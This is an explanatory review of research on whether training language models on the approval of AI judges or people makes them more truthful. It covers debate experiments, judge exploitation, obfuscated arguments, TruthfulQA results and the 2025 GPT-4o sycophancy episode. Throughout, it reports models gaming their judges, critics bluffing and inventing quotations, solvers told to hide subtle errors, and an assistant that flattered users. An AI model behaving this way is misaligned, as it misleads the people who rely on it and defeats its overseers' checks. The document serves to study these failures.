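If the critic can always persuade the judge to reject an answer, the solver has no more reason to be correct than if the judge approved everything. For example, if the critic gets the judge to reject 95% of correct answers and 97% of wrong ones, the truth advantage is only 2 percentage points, so the solver gains almost nothing by being right.

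Kenton and colleagues think that debate training with current models will probably lead the players to exploit the judge unless something restricts them. The critic has an advantage because it sees the solution before replying, while the solver has to prepare for whatever the critic might say. A word limit reduces this advantage, but it may also prevent the critic from explaining a subtle error.

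The limit did not make the critic honest. Some runs instructed it to confirm correct solutions and others to present the strongest case against every solution, but training produced the same behaviour in both. The critic often conceded at first but rarely later, and it learned to quibble over the wording of problems as well as to point out real gaps. Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept this in principle, because developers would discard the critic after training and keep only the solver. They compare its role to a determined defence lawyer's, but admit that its capital letters and talk of catastrophic flaws fell short of that ideal.

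Other ways of helping the judge did not work. Kenton and colleagues showed it two solutions and asked which was better, hoping a correct solution would expose a wrong one, but the policy exploited this judge even faster. The experiment was only preliminary, but it matters because the contractors who rated InstructGPT's answers also compared them with each other. Dividing each solution into short numbered steps lowered the peak and made the later decline worse.

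### Models told to give wrong answers

Kenton and colleagues also tested whether training would correct a solver that started out trying to mislead the judge. They instructed it to give a wrong answer, hide a subtle mistake in the reasoning and convince the judge that the solution was correct. Accuracy started much lower than in the ordinary runs, but in the main comparisons it peaked at a similar level, with or without a critic. Late in training, the solver ignored the instruction and solved the problems.

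They hypothesize that solving the problem correctly was the easier way to win. At first the solver was bad at lying. It made leaps that its working did not support, and sometimes even mentioned in its solution that it was supposed to give a wrong answer. The instructions also advised it to work out the correct answer in private before planning the mistake, so in many cases it already had the correct answer and only had to report it.

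This is one of the few experiments in which approval alone moved a solver towards the truth after it began with a strong tendency towards persuasive falsehood. The shift did not last in the runs without a critic, where the solver later learned to exploit the judge. Kenton and colleagues estimate that the solver took the first 20% of training to abandon the instruction behind that tendency, after which exploitation became the main trend. They call the test mild, because an instruction is easier to unlearn than a habit acquired in training. The experiment also does not test Cotra's worry about a model that knows when a lie will succeed.

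### When the judge is weaker still

In another set of runs, Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's step-by-step reasoning and limited its replies to fewer than 50 words, so that it was unlikely to solve the problems itself. Without a critic, the policy exploited this judge faster than it exploited the standard one. Adding a critic helped, and letting the solver answer the critic helped more, so that accuracy nearly matched what the standard judge achieved with a critic alone.

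The judge was still less reliable than the standard one, but its reliability declined at about the same rate. Kenton and colleagues suggest that this rate may matter more for maintaining accuracy than the judge's initial reliability. If so, a small truth advantage that lasts could be more useful to a developer than a large one that the policy soon erodes.

With the weakened judge, the critic often bluffed, invented quotations from the solution or falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem. When the solver could reply, it used bold text, capitals and accusations too. Even so, the solver's first answers became more accurate, and the judge focused more on the mathematics.

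How much weaker the judge is than the policy may not be the important factor. Wang compared pairings in which the judge was ahead of the policy by different amounts, and in two planned comparisons the policy that was further behind fooled its judge sooner. The judge's skill at telling right answers from wrong ones predicted how badly it was eventually fooled better than the gap did. Late in training, the best judge accepted about half of all wrong answers, and the others accepted between 76% and 99%. With only 12 pairings, Wang could not rule out that the gap in ability also mattered.

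Judges that reason before giving a verdict may be harder to exploit. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), policies trained with non-reasoning judges exploited them severely. Policies trained with reasoning judges kept scoring higher when a much larger model graded them, improving slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. But the larger model is also only a judge, so the rapid improvement could reflect better answers or a strategy that earns high scores from both judges.

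### A critic rewarded for the truth

In ordinary debate the critic gains by defeating every solution, right or wrong. Kenton and colleagues also trained critics using the answer key, on solutions from a fixed model. They rewarded one version for classifying each solution correctly, and it learned to do this fairly well. They rewarded the other only if it led the judge to the correct verdict, and it improved slowly.

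The model could recognise correct solutions but had trouble getting the judge to agree. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge may have been too inconsistent to give a clear signal or too reluctant to change its mind. The rewards in the two versions are not directly comparable, and persuading the judge of the truth includes defending correct solutions as well as attacking wrong ones. Still, the unrestricted critic quickly learned to make the judge reject solutions almost every time, which was much easier than getting it to reach the right verdict. This contrast counts somewhat against the view that truth is naturally easier to argue for.

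### Approval gains that a separate check confirms

The size of the gap between approval and correctness also depends heavily on the judge in work outside mathematics. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SeekJudge*, trained models to operate a computer by clicking and typing. The tasks involved a web browser, a presentation program and the operating system, and each came with a scripted rule for checking whether the model had completed it. Wan and colleagues trained policies on the approval of three AI judges, including their own, SeekJudge, and recorded the rule's verdict on the same attempts. A fourth set of policies trained on the rule itself. For a model with eight billion parameters, these were the changes over 75 training steps:

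| Training reward | Gain in approval | Gain on the rule | Rule gain as a share of approval gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeekJudge | +13.7 points | +9.5 points | 69% |
| CUAJudge | +30.1 points | +5.1 points | 17% |
| OS-Themis | +7.9 points | +5.0 points | 63% |
| The rule itself | +16.0 points | +16.0 points | 100% |

A developer who saw only the approval figures would choose CUAJudge, which produced by far the largest gain in approval but almost the smallest gain on the rule. CUAJudge was 7.4 points stricter than the rule at the start and 17.7 points more lenient at the end.

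OS-Themis had the opposite weakness. It remained at least 14 points stricter than the rule on average, and little of its approval gain was unconfirmed, but the policy did not learn much from it either. A judge that is hard to exploit can still train a policy poorly if it rejects too much good work.

On tasks the policies had not trained on, success rose steadily under the rule but ended below its step 15 level under CUAJudge and OS-Themis. SeekJudge did best, averaging 3.3 points above the rule across two models and the three kinds of task. Wan and colleagues used about 1,000 attempts labelled by the rule to convert SeekJudge's ratings into a score. SeekJudge still beat the rule in the one setting where they did not use these labels.

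The rule is not a perfect measure of correctness. On another set of computer tasks, a person who didn't know which verdict was which reviewed 71 attempts on which a strong AI judge and a scripted rule disagreed, and sided with the judge on 48. CUAJudge may therefore have been right to approve some attempts that the rule did not confirm. This probably doesn't explain all of its 25-point discrepancy, because success on new tasks did not improve along with approval.

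### How far the results apply to people

Mathematics gives a judge something firm to check against. Kenton and colleagues warn that when a question has no agreed answer, a judge may find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from merely persuasive or flattering arguments. Accuracy might then rise less before exploitation takes over, or might not rise at all. But their task was also unusually demanding, because the judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct. Finding a flaw in the reasoning wasn't enough, and the judge might have had to solve the problem as well.

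Some of the exploits would probably fail on people. For example, a human rater is unlikely to mistake a sentence in the answer for their own conclusion. A confident tone and invented support are more likely to work on people, since Wen and colleagues' raters accepted wrong answers with made-up quotations even though they could consult the passage. The judge and the policy in the DeepMind experiment also had similar designs and training, so they may have shared blind spots that a person would not have. People have blind spots too, and the experiment cannot show how quickly a policy would find them.

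The judge also never changed, whereas people can notice a trick, warn each other and become stricter. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that strong optimisation will eventually find flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent. In ordinary RLHF, that source is usually the reward model, which stays fixed until developers update it. The DeepMind results are therefore a closer guide to training between those updates than to training in which people judge every answer.

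## Does an opponent who can answer back make wrong answers harder to defend?

The critic in the DeepMind experiment is based on a proposal that Irving, Christiano and Amodei made at OpenAI in 2018. In it, two models answer a question and take turns making short statements, and then a judge picks the winner. The proposal depends on the claim that lying in such a debate is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and his co-authors gave some evidence for this but said that whether it holds in any particular setting is an empirical question.

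"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge might never have thought of passports, but Alice had a reason to look for problems with Bob's answer, and her objection gave him a reason to look for a solution.

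OpenAI hoped that training on such debates would lead both models to tell the truth as convincingly as they could. It also warned that models that have learned to be honest might forget how to defend against dishonesty, and then lose to it when it reappears.

### How an opponent changes the reward

Let t and f again be the acceptance rates of true and false answers when the judge hears no opponent. Suppose an opponent talks the judge out of accepting a share r of the wrong answers it would have approved, and a share s of the correct ones. Then:

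acceptance rate of true answers = t(1 − s)

acceptance rate of false answers = f(1 − r)

The truth advantage grows only if f·r is greater than t·s, so the opponent has to lower approval of wrong answers more than approval of correct ones. The table uses the earlier rater (t = 70%, f = 50%) and a policy that is right half the time. The last two columns give the change in approval, in percentage points. "More convincing" means that the judge would have accepted another ten percentage points of the wrong answers before hearing the opponent.

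| Opponent | True accepted | False accepted | Ten points more accurate | Wrong answers ten points more convincing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 50% | +2 | +5 |
| Precise (r = 60%, s = 10%) | 63% | 20% | +4.3 | +2 |
| Forceful (r = 60%, s = 60%) | 28% | 20% | +0.8 | +2 |

With the precise opponent, the policy gains more approval from accuracy than from persuasion, because correctness is worth more and the opponent defeats most of the wrong answers that persuasion would have got past the judge. The forceful opponent defeats just as many wrong answers but leaves the policy's relative incentives the same as with no opponent.

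These figures assume that the opponent is equally good at exposing plain errors and polished ones. Training would push the policy toward errors that the opponent cannot expose, so r might fall over time.

### Debates about a story the judge cannot read

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on QuALITY, the reading dataset that Wen and colleagues also used. Two copies of a model had access to a science-fiction story and debated a question about it for three rounds. One was assigned the correct answer and the other the most tempting wrong answer. A judge who could not read the story then chose between the two answers. For comparison, a single adviser, called a consultant, argued for the correct answer half the time and for the wrong one otherwise.

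| Who decided | No help | One consultant | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI judge | 48% correct | 54% | 76% |
| Human raters | 60% correct | 78% | 88% |

Consultants defended the right answer half the time, so the truth advantage is twice the accuracy minus one, as in the estimates for Wen and colleagues' raters. The same formula applies to a debate between two answers, since accepting one means rejecting the other. For the AI judge, the truth advantage was therefore about 8 points with a consultant and 52 with a debate. For human judges, it was 56 with a consultant and 76 with a debate.

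Khan and colleagues then made the models more persuasive without training them. In their main method, best-of-N, a model wrote up to 32 versions of an argument and a second model picked the one most likely to convince the judge. In the other method, a model criticised a draft and the debater rewrote it. Neither method used the correct answers.

In a tournament of 20 debaters, models were more persuasive when they argued for the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for stronger debaters. The judge became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as a single consultant became more persuasive, because selection improved the consultant's arguments for wrong answers more than its arguments for right ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models already argued well for correct answers after RLHF, so selection mainly let them explore deceptive arguments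 for wrong ones.

Selecting for the judge's approval therefore had opposite effects depending on whether the judge heard the other side. The result with consultants fits what Wen and colleagues found when they trained a policy on approval with no opponent.

#### How much depended on verified quotations

A tool marked the quotations that matched the story word for word, and the judge had instructions to trust only those. When Khan and colleagues removed the quotations, the AI judge became less accurate, because a model defending a wrong answer could lie more easily. When they removed the arguments instead, the judge became more accurate than it was with both.

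Even with an opponent present, free argument helped the wrong side more than the right one. The truth had an advantage largely because the story contained better evidence for it and nobody could fake that evidence. Khan and colleagues accept that, without a tool to prevent faked evidence, a debater could invent a different story in which its answer was correct, and the judge would have no way to find out. OpenAI had similarly argued that two models cannot usefully debate whether a coin landed on heads if nobody ever reveals the coin.

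Human raters most often misjudged debates because the debater arguing for the correct answer made a weak case, usually by choosing poor quotations. Letting raters ask questions during the debate did not make them more accurate.

### Training models to win debates

Choosing the best of several arguments leaves the model unchanged. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) instead trained an eight-billion-parameter model on debates against itself, again about stories that the judge could not read. At each turn, the model wrote two speeches for the same side, and training favoured the one that left the judge more confident in that side. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo fine-tuned on human verdicts, partly because the untuned version agreed with consultants 72% of the time.

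Training raised the debater's win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%, and the judge became 4 percentage points more accurate. Consultants trained in a similar way also convinced the judge more often, in 50% of cases rather than 36%, but the judge's accuracy with them did not improve.

The two kinds of training also produced different habits. By the end of training, the debater quoted 96% more words in its speeches than at the start. The consultant seemed to quote less, although that change was barely significant, and in its second speech it mostly reused quotations from its first. Debaters that convinced the training judge also tended to convince GPT-4o, which was not used in training (a correlation of 0.98). For consultants, the correlation was only 0.51, so they had probably learned tricks specific to the training judge.

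Arnesen and colleagues also varied what the judge read, which helps to show where the benefit of debate came from:

| What the judge read | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| A consultant for each answer, judged separately and then combined | 72% |
| A consultant for each answer, read together | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

The judge was just 2 points more accurate after a debate, where the models could respond to each other, than after reading both consultants together, where they could not. Accuracy was the same after one-round debates, in which neither model could respond to the other, as after two-round debates. The judge apparently benefited from seeing a case for each answer and hardly at all from the refutations. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that even those 2 points may come from the training, since an opponent's presence discourages a model from learning to exploit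 the judge.

This is a problem for the original claim, which was about refuting lies. The experiment gives little evidence that refutation helped, but the models were small and may have been poor at it, so the result doesn't show that refutation can never help.

Both experiments also leave open whether approval teaches a model to be right, because the researchers assigned each debater an answer. A model defending a wrong answer could not gain approval by switching to the right one. The experiments measured whether the judge chose well, and later work has looked more closely at whether a model's own answers improve.

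### When the judge can see the whole problem

A debater who has read a story the judge can't see can help the judge by quoting the right passage. In mathematics or programming, the judge can see the whole problem, so an opponent has to help the judge reason about it. Kenton and colleagues tried debate on such tasks in 2024, two years before their training experiment. According to Arnesen and colleagues, the 2024 study reproduced the earlier pattern in reading comprehension but not on other kinds of task. The early results may therefore have had more to do with finding evidence than with exposing bad arguments.

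In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used newer models to look for a condition that predicts when debate helps. A stronger model proposed a solution to a programming problem or to a visual puzzle from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. Another copy of the same model acted as a critic and could agree or disagree with the solution. A weaker judge then decided whether the solution was correct. In the comparison version, the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

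The judge's score, macro-F1, averages how well the judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge that approves everything scores badly.

| Debater | Judge | Task | Change in judge's score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +7.3 or +14.0, depending on instructions |
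| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 (could be chance) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (could be chance) |

In the three pairings where debate helped, the judge's acceptance rate for wrong answers fell by 7.3 to 10 points, while its rejection rate for correct answers stayed roughly the same. The truth advantage therefore grew by about 7 to 10 points, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers, as the original proposal would predict.

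Debate helped only when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Models were better at checking solutions than at producing them in all five pairings, so that advantage alone was not enough. The judge also had to check the critic's objections for itself. In the two pairings without a benefit, judges often stopped checking once they had a critic's opinion to summarise. The gpt-oss judge worked through the problem in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one.

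Elasky and colleagues studied five pairings, and the two conditions held or failed together in every one, so they cannot say which condition matters more. They also acknowledge that the critic's lead over the judge is hard to separate from other differences in ability. Still, it makes sense to require a critic that is better than the judge, because one that is no better has no extra information about correctness to give.

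When debate helped, the judge's score was within 3 points of the critic's own. This suggests the judge largely adopted the critic's verdict, which is useful as long as the critic is sincere. These critics were not trained to win debates and could agree with a correct solution. With a critic trained to win every debate, like the one in the DeepMind experiment, the judge might need to be the better classifier.

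Later rounds of argument made no measurable difference here either. In 94% to 99% of cases, judges who saw only the critic's opening message reached the same verdict as judges who saw the whole debate. Having someone look for a mistake seems to matter much more than a long exchange about it. However, Elasky and colleagues did not train any model on these verdicts, and they point out that later rounds might still be useful in training.

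### Does winning more debates make a model more accurate?

Arcadia Alignment studied the accuracy of the model proposing the solution, which is closer to what training would change. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. After reading each exchange, a weaker judge estimated the chance that the solution was correct. The researchers could then work out which solutions would win under weak or strong selection, without training any models. Each question required about 52,500 answers and cost around $500, so the main experiment covered only 28 questions.

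On programming problems, selecting the solutions the judge liked best raised their win rate but lowered their accuracy. On visual puzzles, the same selection raised accuracy by about 20 points. Adding a critic before the judge's verdict prevented the drop in accuracy on programming problems and also raised accuracy on mathematical proofs written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Letting the proposer reply to the critic helped further on the programming problems and puzzles but made results worse on the proofs.

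With a critic present, winning more often usually went with being right more often, whereas approval without a critic was a less reliable guide to correctness. Some of debate's benefit could have come from the extra computation. When Arcadia Alignment instead let the proposer think for about as long as a whole debate, this worked less well than debate on programming and the puzzles, but better on the proofs.

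Selecting the most damaging critiques as well brought no clear further gain. If this also holds in training, a developer could get most of the benefit from a fixed critic, which would take less compute and avoid teaching the critic to exploit the judge. But the policy might eventually find errors that a fixed critic always misses. Selecting among 50 solutions to one question cannot show whether a policy would discover a trick that works on every question.

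#### A critic can win for the wrong reason

One of Arcadia Alignment's examples shows how hard it is to tell a good critique from a convincing one. A program used a formula to predict the average number of random moves needed to visit every point of a star-shaped network. In the simplest two-armed network the critics tried, the walker starts in the middle of a line of three points and has to visit both ends. The formula gives 6 moves.

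One critique also gave 6 as the answer, and the judge still gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. Another gave 4 as a refutation of the formula, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. The right answer is 5, because the first move always reaches one end and getting from there to the other takes four more moves on average. Arcadia Alignment nevertheless presents the second critique as a successful counterexample.

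The judge reached the correct verdict because of a wrong calculation. The same critique would have counted equally against a correct program that answered 5. When a critic lowers the acceptance rate of wrong answers, it can therefore appear to be exposing errors when the judge is in fact responding to a confidently stated number. That response would also lower the acceptance rate of correct programs.

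#### Better answers from a worse judge

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work on debate, including a training experiment with a weaker AI judge. Accuracy on mathematics problems rose, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

A critic can make a judge less accurate and still increase the truth advantage. Suppose a policy is right 80% of the time, and a judge accepts 90% of its correct answers and 60% of its wrong ones. The judge's verdicts are then right 80% of the time. Now suppose the critic learns to attack every answer in harsh language, and the acceptance rates fall to 50% and 10%. Only 58% of the verdicts are now right, because the judge rejects half of the correct answers. But the truth advantage has grown from 30 points to 40, so the policy has more to gain from being right.

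Most debate experiments measure the judge's accuracy, but this is a poor guide to how debate would affect a policy in training, because a judge can become less accurate and still provide a better incentive. This doesn't hold when the critic wins almost every time, as in Kenton and colleagues' early runs.

### Is it easier to argue for what a model believes?

A debater that has to defend a wrong answer might believe it. It would then not be lying in the usual sense, and might argue as well as the opponent defending the right answer. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tried to separate belief from correctness by using questions with no agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas.

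Carro and colleagues first asked four models for their opinions several times, in different words, and kept the 145 questions on which every model was consistent. The models then debated these questions in front of another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. All four were more persuasive when they argued for their own opinion. The researchers take this as evidence that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

But the judge may have shared the debaters' opinions. On a given question, it sided with the same position in about 85% of its verdicts, regardless of which models were arguing. If models from different companies tend to have similar moral views, a debater arguing for its own opinion would often be arguing for the judge's too, which would give it an advantage even if its arguments were no better.

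A second result fits this explanation. Carro and colleagues had another model rate pairs of arguments by the same debater, one for the debater's own opinion and one against it. The model rated the arguments against the debater's opinion as clearer, more relevant and richer in evidence, so a judge that rewarded the apparent quality of an argument would not have rewarded sincerity here. The researchers suggest that because lying takes effort, it may lead to more elaborate arguments, as it can in people, but they doubt how far the comparison applies to AI.

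The models could also choose which side to defend. When the instructions described a judge whose character clashed with their opinion, they often switched to the side the judge seemed likely to favour. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched less often when they expected an opponent, but the two OpenAI models switched more often. The questions had no correct answers, so the experiment cannot show whether choosing sides this way would make the models less truthful.

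### Do people judge debates better than AI models do?

In the 2026 study, Carro and colleagues returned to questions with correct answers. They chose ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules). They aimed to have about half the participants start with a false belief about the general topic. Each participant chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, then chose again.

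Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a change that chance is unlikely to explain (p = 0.028). A consultant who argued for only one answer did not help, and accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Debate moved the truth advantage from about −17 points to +15, which means people preferred the false statement at first and modestly preferred the true one afterward.

That is a real improvement, but 57.6% is not much better than guessing. Raters in Khan and colleagues' experiment reached 88% with verified quotations, although the tasks were too different for a direct comparison. The debate group also started about ten points below the consultant group, so it had more room to improve. The two groups differed by about 9 points at the end, compared with a gain of 16 points from debate.

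For weaker AI judges, the results were mixed. When the researchers gave the models no starting belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after the debate. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though this could be chance (p = 0.068). Both models were still far more accurate than people after the debate, and people gained more from it partly because they knew less to begin with. A developer choosing a judge for training would care about its final accuracy and how long that accuracy lasts. The experiment could not test how long it lasts because the debaters never learned from the verdicts.

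After the debate, Carro and colleagues also asked some people about a related statement instead of the one they had read about. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. They describe this as a sign that the benefit carries over, but their test gives a p-value of 1.0, so the rise is no real evidence of that.

#### Several judges instead of one

A panel might be harder to exploit if its judges have different blind spots. Among human judges, a weighted vote raised group accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. No method of combining AI judges produced a significant improvement, even with larger panels.

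Discussion could also make AI panels worse. When all the judges were copies of the same model, judges in a correct minority gave up their answer more often than judges in a wrong minority corrected theirs. This happened even when the correct judges had been more confident. With a mix of models, the pattern reversed. So variety among the judges may matter more than their number.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

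A deeper objection to the claim that lies are hard to defend is that an honest opponent may be unable to find the flaw. An example in OpenAI's paper shows the problem. Alice states how many prime numbers there are up to some very large limit, and how many of them are in the lower half of that range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one of the halves must be wrong, and Bob, her opponent, has to say which. Alice then divides that half in two, and they continue until they disagree about a single number, which the judge can check.

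Bob wins whenever Alice lies, but only if he can tell at each step where the error is. The theorem the example illustrates assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power. Suppose only one half contains a mistake at each division, and Bob has strong reasons to think the total is wrong but has to guess which half to pursue. After ten divisions, he would still be on the right track in about one in a thousand debates.

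Barnes and Christiano described the general form of this problem in 2020 as obfuscated arguments. A debater presents a long argument for a false conclusion. At least one step must be wrong, but neither side can say which. The honest opponent can only say that there is a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest opponent could say the same about a long argument that is sound. If the judge accepts every argument in which nobody has found a flaw, more false answers will be accepted, but rejecting such arguments means rejecting more true answers that need a long argument.

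The experiments so far give little evidence of how often obfuscation would happen. Arnesen and colleagues acknowledge that stronger models might learn to confuse the judge this way. Elasky and colleagues say the theoretical analysis does not apply directly to their set-up. The critics in that set-up could often point to a specific failure, such as an input that broke a program. Obfuscation is a greater danger for questions such as whether a research plan will work, where the case may rest on many uncertain assumptions and no single test can settle the answer.

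In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate, which does not require the opponent to locate the flaw. One model, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, gives a probability for each. The prover can then dispute one estimate as too high or too low, and the debate continues about that smaller claim.

A simplified example shows why this might help. Suppose an argument has ten steps that must all be true, and the estimator can detect that one is false but not which. It can give each step a 90% chance of being true. If the judge treats the steps as independent, the probability that all ten are true is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%, which gives the judge a reason to doubt the conclusion even though nobody has found the mistake.

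Small doubts can add up in the same way against a sound argument. The theoretical guarantee therefore requires an honest prover to have an argument whose conclusion does not depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of its parts. Some true claims may have no such argument, and a judge could still reject those claims.

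## What has training on the approval of ordinary people done to truthfulness?

Most of the training experiments so far used automatic checkers or AI models in place of people. Companies also train their assistants on people's reactions, and these people differ in how much they can check. A paid annotator works from instructions that mention truthfulness. A user who clicks a thumbs-up may have asked the question because they didn't know the answer. A shopper can't test a claim about a product until the product arrives. The effects on truthfulness range from a large gain to a large loss.

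### Paid annotators and popular myths

The best-known evidence that approval can make a model more truthful comes from InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tempt models to repeat popular falsehoods, such as the idea that coughing can stop a heart attack. A reply like "I have no comment" can count as true without telling anyone anything, so they also counted the answers that were both true and informative. For the largest model, these were the results at each stage of training:

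| Stage | True | True and informative |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 28% | 25% |
| After imitating the contractors' answers | 52% | 27% |
| After training on approval | 76% | 75% |
| Approval mixed with further practice at predicting text (InstructGPT) | 71% | 69% |

Imitation nearly doubled the share of true answers, but almost all of the additional true answers were uninformative. Training on approval then nearly tripled the share that were both true and informative. The reward came from contractors' preferences on other prompts, with no answer key, so here training on approval made a model more correct by a separate measure.

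Two conditions favoured truthfulness. The text that GPT-3 learned from probably contained both the myths and their corrections, so the model could already produce many of the right answers. The contractors also had a reasonable chance of recognising false claims, because OpenAI generally told them to skip tasks for which they lacked the expertise. But when they rated answers for training, they put helpfulness above truthfulness, and OpenAI reversed that order only for the final evaluations.

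The size of the gain is less certain than it looks in the table, where the figures come from AI models trained to recognise true and informative answers. When people judged the answers, Ouyang and colleagues described the improvement as small but significant. The gain also depended on the wording of the prompt. When the prompt told the models to reply "I have no comment" unless they were completely certain, 32% of InstructGPT's answers were true and informative, compared with 24% of GPT-3's. This reduced InstructGPT's lead from 44 points to 7. The smallest InstructGPT model was slightly less truthful than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

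InstructGPT also made up less information in tasks such as summarising a text that the user had supplied, with the rate falling from 41% for GPT-3 to 21%. Raters can check for this kind of error by comparing the summary with the text. But these figures come from the contractors' own ratings, so they count only the inventions the contractors noticed. Like Wen and colleagues' raters, the contractors may have missed some, so the true rate may be higher than 21% and the improvement smaller than it looks.

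OpenAI told its contractors to reward admissions of uncertainty, and it suspects that this is why InstructGPT sometimes hedged on simple questions. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that nobody could accurately predict it. The model also sometimes accepted false premises. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories. OpenAI attributes this to a shortage of training prompts with false premises.

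### Better answers without more knowledge

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a similar pattern. GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA before feedback training, but much better afterwards. Yet the training made no difference to its average score on multiple-choice questions from academic and professional exams. Feedback training seems to have changed which answers GPT-4 gave more than it changed the knowledge stored in the model.

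TruthfulQA is well suited to showing that kind of change. One of its questions asks whether you can teach an old dog new tricks, and the correct answer contradicts the familiar saying. A model that has learned both the fact and the saying can improve just by giving the fact more often. The result is therefore weak evidence that training on approval can make a model work out answers it has not already learned.

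The gain on TruthfulQA may also have causes other than human approval. OpenAI did not check whether the feedback data contained questions from TruthfulQA, and it added rewards from versions of GPT-4 that classified answers according to a written rubric. These rewards mainly taught the model to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so they probably don't explain the gain, but they make it harder to attribute all of it to human approval.

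Training after the initial stage also made GPT-4's confidence less reliable. Before that training, the probability the model assigned to an answer generally matched the chance that the answer was right. The match was much worse afterwards on the same questions, so the earlier model's probabilities would have been more useful to a developer trying to find likely mistakes.

*More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) found the opposite effect on TruthfulQA. Accuracy fell by an average of 25% across several models and two training methods. But the models had to choose from four or five answers instead of writing their own, and most of the decline came from the imitation stage, before any training on approval. The format may explain part of the conflict, because imitation in OpenAI's experiment made answers truer mostly by making them uninformative, which a model cannot do when it has to pick from a list.

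The effect of approval is harder to isolate in more recent assistants. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that ChatGPT's training rewards answers for being correct, helpful and safe, as well as for being liked by users. If a new version makes fewer factual errors, any of these rewards could be responsible, as could better training before the feedback stage. OpenAI also acknowledges that it had used its tests for hallucination (stating invented facts) more to track progress than to block launches, and promises to treat hallucination as a reason to block them in future.

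### When users' clicks entered the reward

OpenAI published that account because one of these rewards had caused trouble. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

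The update had introduced a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Suppose the main reward scores a correction 0.2 higher than agreement with the user's mistake, while the clicks score it 0.3 lower. Agreement then earns more than correction once the clicks make up over 40% of the total weight. Near that point, a developer could reverse what the policy learns by changing the weights slightly, even if the users and the main reward stayed the same.

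Clicks carry useful information. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and a user whose program crashes has good reason to click it. But someone who is told that a doubtful business plan is brilliant may not find out otherwise for months, and by then the click has already counted toward the reward. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

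The tests before launch had the same weakness. OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But this trial also measured approval, so it could not show that the model had learned to win approval in the wrong way. OpenAI had no specific launch test for sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the positive results from users and released the model.

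User feedback then helped to expose the problem. OpenAI monitored it along with other signs from early use, and within about two days of the release it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. This is somewhat reassuring, but the flattery was blatant and ChatGPT has an enormous number of users. A subtle factual error in a specialised field would attract far less attention.

The episode is good evidence that users' approval can favour agreement, but OpenAI published no figures on how many more false statements the model made. The update also changed several other things, including how the model used its memory of past conversations. OpenAI thinks memory sometimes made the sycophancy worse, though it has no evidence that this happened broadly.

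### How a preference for agreement grows

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on a learned reward makes a model more sycophantic. In their prompts, the user states or implies a false belief. In the simplest version, each answer either agrees with the belief or does not. They treat training as multiplying each answer's probability by e^(βr) and then rescaling, where r is the answer's reward and β measures how strongly training optimises for reward.

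Let p be the share of answers that agree with the user before training. Let A be the average of e^(βr) among the agreeing answers, C the average among the others, and Z the average among all answers. Then:

change in the share that agrees = p(1 − p)(A − C) / Z

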